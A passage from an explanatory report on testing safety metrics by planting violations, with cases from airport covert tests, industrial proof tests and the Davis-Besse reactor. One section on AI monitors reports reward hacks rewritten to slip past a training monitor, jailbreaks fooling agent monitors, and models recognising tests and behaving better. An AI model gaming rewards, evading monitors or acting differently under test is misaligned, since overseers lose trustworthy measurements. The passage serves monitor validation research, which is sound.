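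Correlations would also be equal in both directions if neither the survey scores nor the incidents changed first. If some sites are always untidy and always have more fires, a survey taken at any time will correlate with the fires before and after it. To show that the survey gives a warning, researchers would need to find that incidents rose after a site's score fell, which a single survey can't test.

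The study also found few significant correlations. Of the 288 it reports, 15 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 14 if the tests were independent. The tests are not independent, and 14 of the 15 significant results concern two statements, housekeeping and prompt correction, so there may well be a real relation. But only 5 of the 15 relate the survey to later incidents. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that yearly totals might hide relations over shorter periods, and that nobody knows how long a survey's predictions last.

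The agent company could run the missing test on its own records. Suppose it believes that customers start cancelling the agent's tasks midway before violations rise. It would compare weekly changes in cancellations with changes in confirmed violations one, two and three weeks later and the same number of weeks earlier, dating each violation to when the agent acted. If cancellations match the earlier violations as closely as the later ones, they give no warning. The result would be hard to interpret if the company already fixes the agent in response to cancellations, because the fixes would prevent the violations that would have followed.

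## Can a metric be tested by causing violations on purpose?

The agent company can't count the real violations that its monitor misses, but it can plant violations, which engineers call seeds, and count how many of those it misses. If it plants 30 and its reviewers confirm 18, it knows that it missed 12 and can look up which ones.

### Where to plant a seed

The company starts by listing the kinds of violation its assumption covers, such as reading, sharing or deleting files outside the agent's scope, and decides how many seeds of each kind it needs. Next it chooses where to insert them in the chain between the agent's action and the weekly count. Someone outside the review team plants the seeds and keeps a list hidden from the reviewers, who know that seeds exist but not which flags come from them. At the end, the company counts the seeds that reached the final metric and finds the step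 where each of the others dropped out.

A seed tests only the steps that come after it.

| Where the company plants the seed | Steps that the seed tests | What the seed can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Among the flags waiting for review | Review and counting | Violations that the monitor misses |
| Among the logs the monitor is about to read | Flagging, review and counting | Logs that the monitor never reads |
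| In the log store | Sampling and all later steps | Actions that leave no log |
| As a real action in a test customer's account | Logging and all later steps | Whether the agent's own violations look the same |

If the company plants test violations in the log store, the monitor will keep catching them at the usual rate even after the agent gets a tool that writes no logs.

Planting seeds earlier tests more steps but requires more seeds. The company detects only 15% of all violations, so four or five of 30 seeds planted in the log store would be counted. If four were counted, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 4% to 31%. The company already knows what share of the logs the monitor reads, so it is better to plant most seeds in logs it reads and only a few further upstream.

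A few deliberate violations are enough to find a step that is completely broken. A monitor that catches 60% of violations misses five in a row only about 1% of the time, so five straight misses suggest a fault. A few such tests would have exposed the disconnected check that Zhang and colleagues found, and shown OpenAI that its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident.

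### Planted records, live drills and induced breaches

The easiest test is to plant a fake record, such as a log of the agent sending a folder to the wrong supplier in a task that never happened. The company can produce dozens of these without putting any customer at risk, but they test only how the company handles records.

In a live drill, someone actually carries out the violation. For example, an employee could use the agent's account to delete a folder that belongs to an invented customer. This tests whether the deletion leaves a log, how long the alarm takes to go off, and whether the people on call revoke the agent's access. A planted record can't test whether they revoke access, because there is no agent to stop.

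An induced breach changes the behavior that the assumption describes. The company runs a copy of its service with invented customers, alters the agent so that it exceeds its scope three times as often, and checks whether the weekly count crosses the threshold. This comes closest to the deliberate change that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. It shows whether the metric moves when the assumption fails, whereas planted records and drills show only that the company can catch single events.

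It is also the most expensive test. A realistic week takes 2 million tasks, and even with violations tripled the count would reach seven in only 79% of weeks, so a single week below seven wouldn't prove that the link is broken. Engineers could save money by raising the violation rate to 1 in 1,000 and running 20,000 tasks, which would also produce about 20 violations. But the reviewers would see three real violations and hardly any false flags, instead of three real ones among 53 flags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that airport screeners detect threats less well when threats are rare. The cheaper test would probably overstate how well the reviewers do in an ordinary week.

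### What 30 seeds can show

If the monitor and reviewers catch 18 of 30 seeds, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 77%. At its assumed limit of five violating events a week in the logs the monitor reads, the company should therefore expect between about 2 and 4 confirmed alerts a week. This uncertainty affects how well the threshold of seven works.

| True sensitivity | Alerts expected at the limit | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Chance of an alarm in a week if violations triple |
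|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2.0 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.4% | 79% |
| 77% | 3.9 | 10% | 94% |

Thirty seeds are also too few to settle whether the agent is within its limit of 20 violating events a week. If the company confirms three alerts a week on average over a long period, there could be anywhere from 16 to 30 violating events a week, depending on the true sensitivity. With 180 of 300 seeds caught, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to about 54% to 66%.

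A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If the company catches 30 of 30 seeds, the lowest sensitivity that fits the result at 95% confidence is the value of *Se* for which

*Se*^30 = 0.05

which is about 90%. The monitor could still miss one violation in ten. To show that it misses at most one in a hundred, the company would have to plant 299 seeds and catch them all.

Far fewer seeds are enough to detect a large drop. After the model update that cut the monitor's catch rate to 20%, the company would probably catch about six of 30 new seeds. If the old rate of 60% still held, it would catch 12 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so the drop would be obvious within days. But this works only if the new seeds resemble the new violations. If the company planted the same 30 seeds as before the update, it would probably catch about 18 again.

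### Estimating the defects nobody has found

Software engineers have used seeds to estimate how many defects remain in a program. In a method that Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s, one engineer plants defects and others test the program without knowing where they are. If the engineer plants *S* defects, and the testers find *s* of them along with *n* real ones, the estimated number of real defects is

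*n* × *S* / *s*

If the testers find 40 of 50 planted defects and 20 real ones, there are probably about 25 real defects, 5 of them not yet found. This is the capture-recapture calculation again, with the planted defects in place of the marked fish.

The method assumes that planted defects are as easy to find as real ones. But a planted defect is often a simple slip, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, while long-lived real defects may appear only when several parts of a program interact. If testers find 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the real ones, and they have found 20 real defects, then 30 remain, six times the formula's estimate of 5.

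### Undercover tests at American airports

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested airport security for years by sending people through it with fake bombs and weapons. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), Inspector General Roth describes tests at eight airports of different sizes. Auditors from his office, who had no special knowledge or training, tested the whole checkpoint under real conditions. Roth reported failures of technology, procedures and people, with consistent results at every airport.

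The detection rates are classified, but officials told reporters about them. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, and CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reports that government officials confirmed the figure. Three detections in 70 tests give a 95% interval of about 1% to 12% for the detection rate, if the tests were independent. In one test, an alarm went off as the tester walked through the metal detector, but the screeners who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

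Later rounds are harder to compare. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses in staff, equipment and procedures, but no rates. International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats a media source's figure of about 80% for the failure rate. Nobody has published the number of tests or shown that they were equally hard, so the drop from 96% may not reflect an improvement. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) also gives no rates.

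CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS restricted a key finding from the latest round to 13 people, none of them leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. TSA had not sent its required response about five months after the November 2025 final report.

TSA also runs its own undercover tests, which show what happens when staff know about a test. Teams from headquarters and teams from the airports carry out the same scenarios. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, analysed some 15,600 of these tests. In all three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners detected fewer items when the testers came from headquarters, and the gap was larger than TSA's rules allow. For checked baggage, the two teams' results agreed.

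In the tests that GAO's auditors watched, screeners passed every one that airport teams ran but failed many that headquarters ran. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. A contractor had found a similar pattern in 2015. It repeated the undercover tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests (Grover, 2016, *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*).

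TSA had been reporting the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a performance measure, so its official metric overstated how much the screeners caught.

### Threats projected onto X-ray images

Many airports also plant threats without a tester, using software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. In Europe, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

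At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% and 90%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 3 in 70 from the undercover tests to judge screeners' skill. A projected threat appears on the screen, so it tests only whether the screener spots it. It doesn't test whether the machine would show a real bomb clearly, what happens when someone searches the bag, or whether staff find an object hidden under clothing, all of which the undercover testers had to get past.

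Projected threats can also look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, with at least 12 people rating each image. The screeners rated 24% as containing an artefact, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% as showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

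This has a limited effect on the measured rate. Even if screeners recognised all those images as tests and caught them, they would still have caught about 82% of the others. The greater risk is that they learn to look for artefacts, which real bombs don't have.

The seeding system needs checking too. Grover reports that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no results from projected threats in fiscal year 2013. TSA officials said they had switched the feature off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems. Airports with no results may still have been testing, since some older machines could not upload their data automatically.

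### Proof tests of safety equipment

Industrial plants have equipment that does nothing until something goes wrong, such as a switch that shuts off the flow when a tank is too full. If the switch breaks, nobody notices until the tank overfills or someone tests it, so engineers run proof tests at fixed intervals to find hidden faults.

Suppose the switch develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years, and engineers test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the switch is out of action about 1% of the time. This is its average probability of failure on demand. But a test may find only some of the possible faults. If it finds a share *c* of them, and the others stay hidden until the engineers replace the switch after *L* years, the probability is about

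*c* × *u* × *T* / 2 + (1 − *c*) × *u* × *L* / 2

where *u* is the number of hidden faults per year and *T* the number of years between tests. With *c* at 70% and *L* at 10 years, the result is 3.7%. More than four fifths of this comes from the faults that the test can't find, so testing twice as often would hardly help.

A test finds fewer faults if it starts late in the chain from sensor to valve. Sending an electrical signal down the wire checks that the valve closes, but not that the sensor detects rising liquid. To check the sensor, someone has to raise the liquid level or lift the float by hand.

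By the same arithmetic, if the agent company plants seeds every four weeks, a monitor that breaks silently will stay broken for two weeks on average. If the company also planted seeds after every update, it would find faults caused by updates much sooner.

### Staged misbehaviour and AI monitors

AI developers have begun to test their monitors with known or staged misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several results, some of them on reward hacks, in which a model in training gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

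| Monitor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitor for training | Known reward hacks | The monitor reliably detected about 90% |
| Anthropic's monitor for training | A model repeatedly rewrote detected hacks and could see the monitor's reasoning | About 40% of the hacks fell below the severity threshold |
| Monitors tested by METR | Monitors worked with and without access to the agent's reasoning | They caught 80% on average with access and 52% without |
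| Some of Anthropic's monitors for internal agents | A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat them | Basic jailbreaks, texts written to make a model ignore its instructions, reliably fooled them |

The precision of these rates depends on the number of cases. If a monitor catches 9 of 10 hacks, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%.

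The METR result on reasoning also shows why a company has to seed violations again when it improves its monitor. If the agent company's monitor went from 52% to 80%, the expected number of alerts at the limit would rise from 2.6 to 4 a week. The chance of a false alarm at a threshold of seven would rise from under 2% to about 11%, even though the agent hadn't changed.

According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, OpenAI ran its monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding sessions. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what employees notice, but it gives little information about subtle misbehaviour that both would miss.

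Most of these tests check only whether the monitor flags a violation. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the later steps, in which software summarises flagged cases and people review them. Anthropic also sometimes updated its filters without checking how many real cases they discarded. If a monitor catches 90% of violations, the summaries keep 80% of those, and reviewers confirm 80% of what remains, only about 58% of violations are counted. To measure this loss, a developer has to track the violations it planted through to the final count.

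### What if the seeds are unlike real violations?

Engineers can plant only violations they can imagine, and these seeds may be too easy to catch. In one of the reward hacks that Anthropic's monitor missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted it. The agent company can reduce this problem by taking seeds from confirmed violations and customer complaints and changing the details. After an update, the company should run the new agent in a test copy and collect the violations the agent commits. It should also report a separate catch rate for each kind of violation, because a single average depends on the mix of seeds.

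Seeds can also be too hard. In 2013 the head of TSA, John Pistole, called his agency's undercover testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how screening worked. That is a fair objection to a low detection rate from expert testers, but it doesn't apply to the inspector general's 2015 auditors, who had no special training. A company could use both kinds of test. Anthropic's monitor caught about 90% of known hacks and still rated about 60% as severe after repeated rewriting, although Anthropic considers the rewriting test unrealistically hard. The 90% figure is the better guide for an agent that makes no effort to hide, and the 60% figure for one that is trying to get past the monitor.

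Customer complaints provide an independent check on the planted violations. If the company catches 15% of the violations it plants in the log store but only 5% of those that customers complain about, the planted ones are probably too easy to catch.

### What if staff or models recognise the test?

GAO reports that TSA's inspection office tries to keep its undercover tests secret by telling the airport's security director only just before they start, testing several checkpoints at the same time, and leaving after one round, because word spreads quickly. Testers have detailed stories about why they are travelling. The office also discards results from screeners it has tested with the same item before, and it sets the rules for discarding results before the tests begin, so nobody can use them to improve the figures. The agent company can do much of this by varying its seeds, never reusing one,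 and keeping the list away from reviewers.

AI models can also recognise tests. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so an induced breach could produce fewer violations than the same breach would in real use. In a 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

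For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute reconstructed real sessions from the institute's own use of a coding agent so that they could compare how suspicious a model is in real work and in tests. Some dangerous tasks will probably always make a model suspicious, but if real work includes the same tasks, the model should be equally suspicious there, and the test remains a fair guide. The results are less reliable if the test environment causes the suspicion, for example because the files look invented.

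Planted records avoid the problem of an agent suspecting a test, because no agent is running. But a monitor that is a language model may flag a planted record because it looks artificial. The company can test this by planting harmless records made in the same way. If the monitor flags those more often than ordinary harmless records, it is partly reacting to how the company makes the planted records, and the measured catch rate is too high.

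### Could a drill cause harm?

A drill can do damage if the test item is real, or if someone fails to restore the system afterwards. In December 2005 a petrol tank overfilled at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. British investigators found that the test lever had disabled an independent switch meant to stop the flow, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held the lever in the operating position.

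The agent company should therefore use invented customers, data it can lose without harm, and a way to stop the drill immediately. Afterwards it should check that everything is back to normal, ideally with one more seed. For actions it could not undo, such as sending confidential files to an outsider, it should plant records or use a test copy. The copy must be properly isolated, unlike OpenAI's test environment when its agents reached Hugging Face.

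A drill can also lead staff to mistake a real emergency for an exercise. Reviewers should treat every flag as real, and the company should tell them whether it was a seed only after they have recorded their decision.

### Keeping seeds out of the count

Deliberately caused violations make a system look worse than it is if they are left in its statistics. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months, and that many came from staff who were deliberately testing it. Without a separate count of the alerts caused by testing, the total can't be used to measure how often the system misbehaves.

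The agent company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it plants 30 seeds in one week and catches 18, the count for that week will be about 21 instead of 3. It can subtract the seeds by their identifiers, but forgetting just one caught seed each week raises the chance of a false alarm from 3.4% to about 8%. Mistaking a real violation for a seed and removing it is worse, because that hides what the metric is meant to detect. The company should therefore remove only cases on its list, even if others look like tests.

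Subtracting seeds doesn't remove their effect on the reviewers. In a week with 18 caught seeds, the reviewers see 71 flags instead of 53, and about 30% of the flags look like real violations, up from 6%. The reviewers may then pay more attention, which would raise the measured catch rate above its normal level. Planting two seeds a week for 15 weeks would disturb them less, but an update could change the catch rate before the company had finished measuring it. Planting a few seeds every week, with a larger batch after each update, is a reasonable compromise.

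## Would the metric have warned of past accidents?

Planted violations test a metric only against failures that engineers thought of. Past failures include some that nobody anticipated, so a company can also check what its metric would have shown before each of them, which is called retrospective validation. This takes little work if the old records survive, but it is easy to do badly.

### Replaying old records

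Suppose the agent company has three years of stored logs, or 39 four-week periods. It runs a much better monitor over them and finds that violating events exceeded the assumed limit in 4 periods, each after an update, and stayed within it in the other 35. It then recomputes the old metric for every period, using the monitor, share of logs read and review delays of the time, and leaving out anything it learned later. A period counts as an alarm if at least one of its weeks had seven or more confirmed alerts.

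| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption failed (4 periods) | 3 | 1 |
| Assumption held (35 periods) | 5 | 30 |

The metric caught three of the four failures. Five of its eight alarms were false, about as many as chance would produce at this threshold. The company also needs to know whether each alarm would have come in time to prevent the first deletion of a customer's data.

| Update | Day of the alarm | Day of the first deletion | Warning time |
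|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 27 | 13 days |
| B | 14 | 18 | 4 days |
| C | 21 | 12 | None |
| D | No alarm | 25 | None |

Engineers need seven days to restore the old version, so the metric would have prevented the deletion only after update A.

Replaying only the four failures would have shown that the metric catches 75% of them, but a metric that goes off at random in three quarters of all periods would catch the same share on average. The company can tell the two apart by also replaying the 35 quiet periods, provided these resemble the periods with failures. For example, if all four failures followed updates, the quiet periods should include plenty of updates too.

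Four failures are also too few for a precise estimate, since detecting three of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The company must also have learned of the failures from something other than the metric, or the metric would automatically score 100%.

Adjusting the metric until it catches all the known failures is misleading. Lowering the threshold from seven alerts to six might catch the failure after update D, but it would also produce false alarms in about 10 of the 35 quiet periods. Choosing a metric after the event is even more misleading. If each of the 600 metrics that NASA collected before the loss of Columbia had a 5% chance of crossing a threshold in any month, about 30 would have done so by chance in the month before the loss. Even after a second accident, one or two would probably have crossed their thresholds before both.

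The company can reduce this problem by using some failures to choose the metric and threshold, then testing them on the others. Registering predictions before anyone can know the outcomes is a stricter test.

Hindsight also affects how people read old records. An engineer who knows that a period ended badly will notice an odd log entry that looked harmless at the time, so whoever judges the records should not know which periods ended in failure. Accident investigators can rarely arrange this, and the best-documented failure of a safety indicator comes from an accident investigation.

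### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, heats water under high pressure inside a steel vessel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel has a bolted steel lid, called the head, and 69 tubes, called nozzles, passed through it. Dry boric acid crystals do little harm to steel, but boric acid in solution can corrode carbon steel quickly.

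In March 2002, during an inspection for cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a nozzle tipped over after workers had machined it for repair. Staff then found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches in the surrounding steel. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the coolant.

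The lining was not designed for that purpose, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Its inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The two-year shutdown cost about $640 million, including repairs and replacement power.

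The safety assumption that failed dated from 1993, when the industry argued, and NRC agreed, that cracked nozzles were not an urgent danger. They assumed that if a crack leaked coolant, staff looking for boric acid deposits would find the leak well before the head lost much steel.

At Davis-Besse, staff found deposits on the head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000. They attributed the deposits to leaks from joints higher up, although they had found no such leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998. They also believed that the head was too hot for the acid to stay wet. In 1996 an engineer noted that staff could inspect only 50 to 60% of the head because the openings were too small. At least 11 times, FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, put off a modification that would have added larger openings.

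### What did the leakage indicator show?

In April 2000, NRC began rating reactors on performance indicators and inspection findings, each of which gets a colour. Green means acceptable performance, and White, Yellow and Red mean increasingly serious problems. NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Leakage* defines the indicator closest to the problem at Davis-Besse as the highest leakage in a quarter, as a percentage of the limit in the plant's technical specifications.

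Davis-Besse's limit for leakage from unidentified sources was 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, and the indicator would turn White above half of that. The plant's leakage never exceeded 0.5 gallons a minute while the indicator was in force. GAO found that Davis-Besse received only Green ratings until the cavity was discovered.

| Period | Unidentified leakage (gallons a minute) | Colour, applying the indicator to all periods |
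|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | About 0.06 or less | Green |
| Peak in 1999 | 0.8 | White |
| After repairs in 1999, until the 2002 shutdown | 0.15 to 0.25 | Green |

The indicator would have turned White in 1999 if it had existed, and NRC's task force says that inspectors would then have reviewed the cause. Counting this as a hit in a retrospective test would be generous, because most of the leakage came from a relief valve that FirstEnergy had temporarily allowed to discharge into the building around the reactor. Once FirstEnergy restored the pipes and the leakage fell, the indicator would have returned to Green while the head continued to corrode. The inspectors would have found the nozzle only if they had asked why leakage was still several times its old level.

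A lower threshold of 0.12 gallons a minute, twice the old leakage level, would have kept the alarm on from late 1998 until the shutdown. But that threshold is chosen with hindsight, and the alarm would have gone off mainly for other reasons. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity leaked only 0.025 gallons (about 95 millilitres) a minute, which explains between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the lasting rise in leakage. At a plant with no other new leaks, the same nozzle would have raised the reading from 0.06 to 0.085 gallons a minute, still below the lower threshold.

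The measurement was too imprecise to support a much lower threshold. Operators estimate leakage by comparing how much coolant the system should contain with how much it does, then subtracting known leaks. GAO notes that the result can vary from day to day between negative and positive, which would easily hide a leak of 0.025 gallons a minute.

The main fault was therefore that nothing linked the metric to the assumption. The leakage limit, set in 1973, was based on what instruments could detect at the time, not on a calculation of how much leakage it takes to corrode a vessel head. Available test results showed that boric acid solution could remove about 4 inches of steel a year at leakage rates too small for the existing systems to measure directly. NRC's task force found that some people in the agency knew of these results but most staff did not.

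The metric was reasonable for detecting large leaks. In 1993 NRC staff recognised that the industry would be prudent to consider better ways of detecting small ones, but NRC did not require this and operators did not install them. France and Sweden installed more sensitive systems, but NRC says even these can't detect the small leaks typical of cracked nozzles.

An indicator for the 1993 assumption would have had to measure whether the inspections could find a leak, for example by recording the share of nozzles that staff could see at each shutdown. At Davis-Besse, that share would have been far below 100% for years. This proposal also benefits from hindsight, but it follows from the wording of the assumption and doesn't depend on knowing where the cavity was.

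### The signs that did change

Other quantities at the plant changed a great deal. Before 1998, staff seldom had to clean the coolers that chill the air around the reactor, but between November 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times. Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day. In 1999 a laboratory found rust in the filters and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

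Yet the number of cooler cleanings would have been a misleading indicator. Staff cleaned the coolers 17 times in the roughly six months before the repairs of May 1999, but only 11 times in the following two years. The rate fell by more than 80% while the cavity was probably growing. After May 2001 they did not clean the coolers at all, but at the shutdown they removed 15 five-gallon buckets of boric acid from them. The count depended on when staff decided to clean and on how much boric acid the coolant contained, which falls between refuellings.

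Rust was a more specific sign, because it showed that carbon steel was corroding somewhere. But FirstEnergy worked on the clogged filters instead of finding the source. It moved the monitors' air sampling points, installed portable air filters and bypassed a cartridge that kept clogging. Anyone reviewing the filter records later could mistake the effect of these measures for a slower leak. To judge rust as an indicator, an investigator would also need to know how often it turns up in the filters of reactors with undamaged heads, which can't be learned from a single plant's history.

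NRC's task force concluded that by the spring of 2000 the agency's inspectors at the plant knew most, if not all, of what they needed to identify the leak. This describes the available information fairly but understates how hard it was to infer a leak from it. A plant typically produces several hundred problem reports a month, and inspectors can follow up only some of them. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not recall seeing them, and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time.

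NRC also paid the plant less attention because it considered the plant a good performer. Five inspection reports in a row discussed leakage in 1999, but NRC's summary of issues at the plant included only two entries from them, both favourable to FirstEnergy. The task force suggested that NRC examine whether it could create an indicator for the number, duration and size of leaks that operators have identified but not repaired. Davis-Besse would have scored badly, since it had restarted several times with known leaks. But the indicator would not have counted the nozzle leak, which nobody had identified. It would have measured how willing the operator was to tolerate leaks, and NRC would need other plants' records to show that this willingness is correlated with corrosion.

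Inspections of other reactors gave a better warning than any of Davis-Besse's own metrics. By late 2001, inspectors had found cracked nozzles at all six other reactors from the same manufacturer. NRC staff estimated how many nozzles would have cracked at Davis-Besse, and the inspection there agreed with their estimate. But the estimate covered only the cracks, and nobody predicted the cavity. NRC had asked for an inspection by the end of 2001 and then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

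### A test that used Davis-Besse as an average plant

Before introducing its performance indicators, the NRC tested them on past data from 17 reactors that senior managers had already classed as superior, average, declining or in need of special attention (*Technical Basis for Performance Indicators*, 2020). The indicators could generally separate the poor plants from the superior ones but were less effective for average plants. The indicators for unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' judgements best.

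This test usefully included average plants as well as troubled ones, but it was weakened by using NRC's own opinion of the plants as the reference standard. NRC made the comparison in the late 1990s and counted Davis-Besse among the four average reactors, although its reactor vessel head was probably already corroding. An indicator that gave no warning about Davis-Besse would therefore have matched the reference standard.

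NRC's method for setting many of its thresholds has a similar limitation. For the boundary between Green and White, staff looked at the highest value each plant had recorded and chose a level that left about 95% of plants Green. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't show that a plant in danger would turn White. A weakness shared by all plants would count as normal. NRC did check some thresholds against models of core damage. For leakage, it relied on the limits in the plants' technical specifications.

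NRC expects a few risk-significant events to occur with little or no advance sign of declining performance, and relies on inspections as well as the indicators. After Davis-Besse, GAO recommended that NRC develop a way to detect early signs of deteriorating safety. NRC disagreed, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants.

### Scoring events by how close they came to core damage

Core damage is so rare that nobody can test an indicator against it directly. NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, provides a more frequent outcome to test against. Its analysts take past events and calculate how likely each was to end in core damage.

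For an event such as a sudden loss of cooling water, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage. Suppose that two backup pumps can each replace the lost supply, and that operators have one more method if both fail. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the last method 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage after the event is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

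or 1 in 100,000. If one of the pumps had been broken when the supply was lost, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Nothing worse may have happened on the day, but the score is a hundred times as high.

For a fault that lasts, such as a pump that stays broken for months, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage:

increase ≈ (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *D*

Here *F*₁ is the expected frequency of core damage with the fault, *F*₀ is the frequency without it, and *D* is the fault's duration in years. A fault that raises the frequency from 2 to 10 per 100,000 years and lasts three months adds 0.00008 × 0.25, or 2 in 100,000, to the probability of core damage. The NRC counts an event or fault as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

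NRC later estimated that the condition of Davis-Besse added a risk of about 6 in 1,000 in the year before the shutdown. That is about 60 times the threshold for a Red rating, NRC's worst, which is an increase of 1 in 10,000 a year. The plant's indicators were Green at the time.

There are enough precursors to test other indicators against them. A researcher can take every precursor over ten years, look up an indicator's values in the preceding quarters, and compare them with values from similar quarters at plants that had no precursor. When NRC staff tested their first set of indicators, they asked whether the indicators declined before precursor events and which ones did so most effectively.

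The scores also measure how serious each miss is. Suppose an indicator warns of ten precursors that each scored 1 in 100,000 but misses one like Davis-Besse. It has caught 10 of 11 events, but those ten account for less than 2% of the total probability of core damage.

NRC used precursors to check a later indicator, which counts emergency shutdowns (scrams) with complications. Every precursor event in the sample that involved a scram and had enough data triggered the indicator. When staff applied it to industry records for 1995 to 2000, it would have rated about 5% of plants White. These results give some evidence on both misses and false alarms.

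But the agreement is partly built in, because the indicator counted the same scrams that made the events precursors. It therefore moved with those events and gave no warning before them. The test also left out precursors that didn't involve a scram, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

The scores depend on a model of the plant, which leaves out whatever its builders did not think of. Analysts also can't score a fault they don't know about. They could calculate the risk at Davis-Besse only after FirstEnergy had found the cavity, so the programme can validate warnings but can't replace them.

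### Do minor events foretell serious ones?

Other researchers have tested whether companies or sites with more minor events also have more serious accidents. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) compared the rates of non-fatal events at major American airlines in the 1990s with their passengers' risk of dying. Airlines with more non-fatal events had a slightly lower death risk, with correlations from about −0.1 for incidents to about −0.3 for serious accidents that killed nobody.

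With only about ten airlines, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study is not evidence that incidents make flying safer. It does mean that a low incident rate was not a useful guide to which of these airlines was least likely to have a fatal crash. Some airlines may have reported their incidents more fully, but this explains the result less well for serious accidents, which are hard to hide. A more likely problem is that a large airline's death rate over several years can depend on one or two crashes.

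Salas and Hallowell reached a more positive result in *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016). Using data from oil and gas projects, they found that leading indicators could help to predict injury rates. Injuries are common enough to make such a test feasible. But the result supports using these indicators to manage injuries, not explosions. BP had a low injury rate before the Texas City disaster, so a low injury rate does not show that the risk of an explosion is low.

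The mining study by Yorio and colleagues comes closer to answering the question because it used deaths as the outcome, but near misses predicted deaths only weakly.

A 2016 review of publications on process safety indicators by Swuste and colleagues found much discussion of what to measure but little empirical evidence that the indicators predict major accidents. A 2024 scoping review from York notes that studies have struggled to find significant relationships.

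Part of the reason is that major accidents are rare. Suppose that sites where a good indicator is in alarm have a major accident in 2% of years, and other sites in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a researcher would need about 2,300 site-years of data from each group. An industry with 500 sites would take more than nine years to produce this much data, even if half the sites were always in alarm. Payne and colleagues' survey of 62 chemical sites was far too small to detect an effect of this size on major accidents.

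A failure to find a relationship in a small study is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Small studies can also exaggerate the relationships they do find. With 500 site-years in each group, the expected counts might be 5 accidents at the sites without an alarm and 10 at the sites with one. If the first group had its expected 5, the second would need at least 15 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could show a tripling of the risk when the true effect was a doubling.

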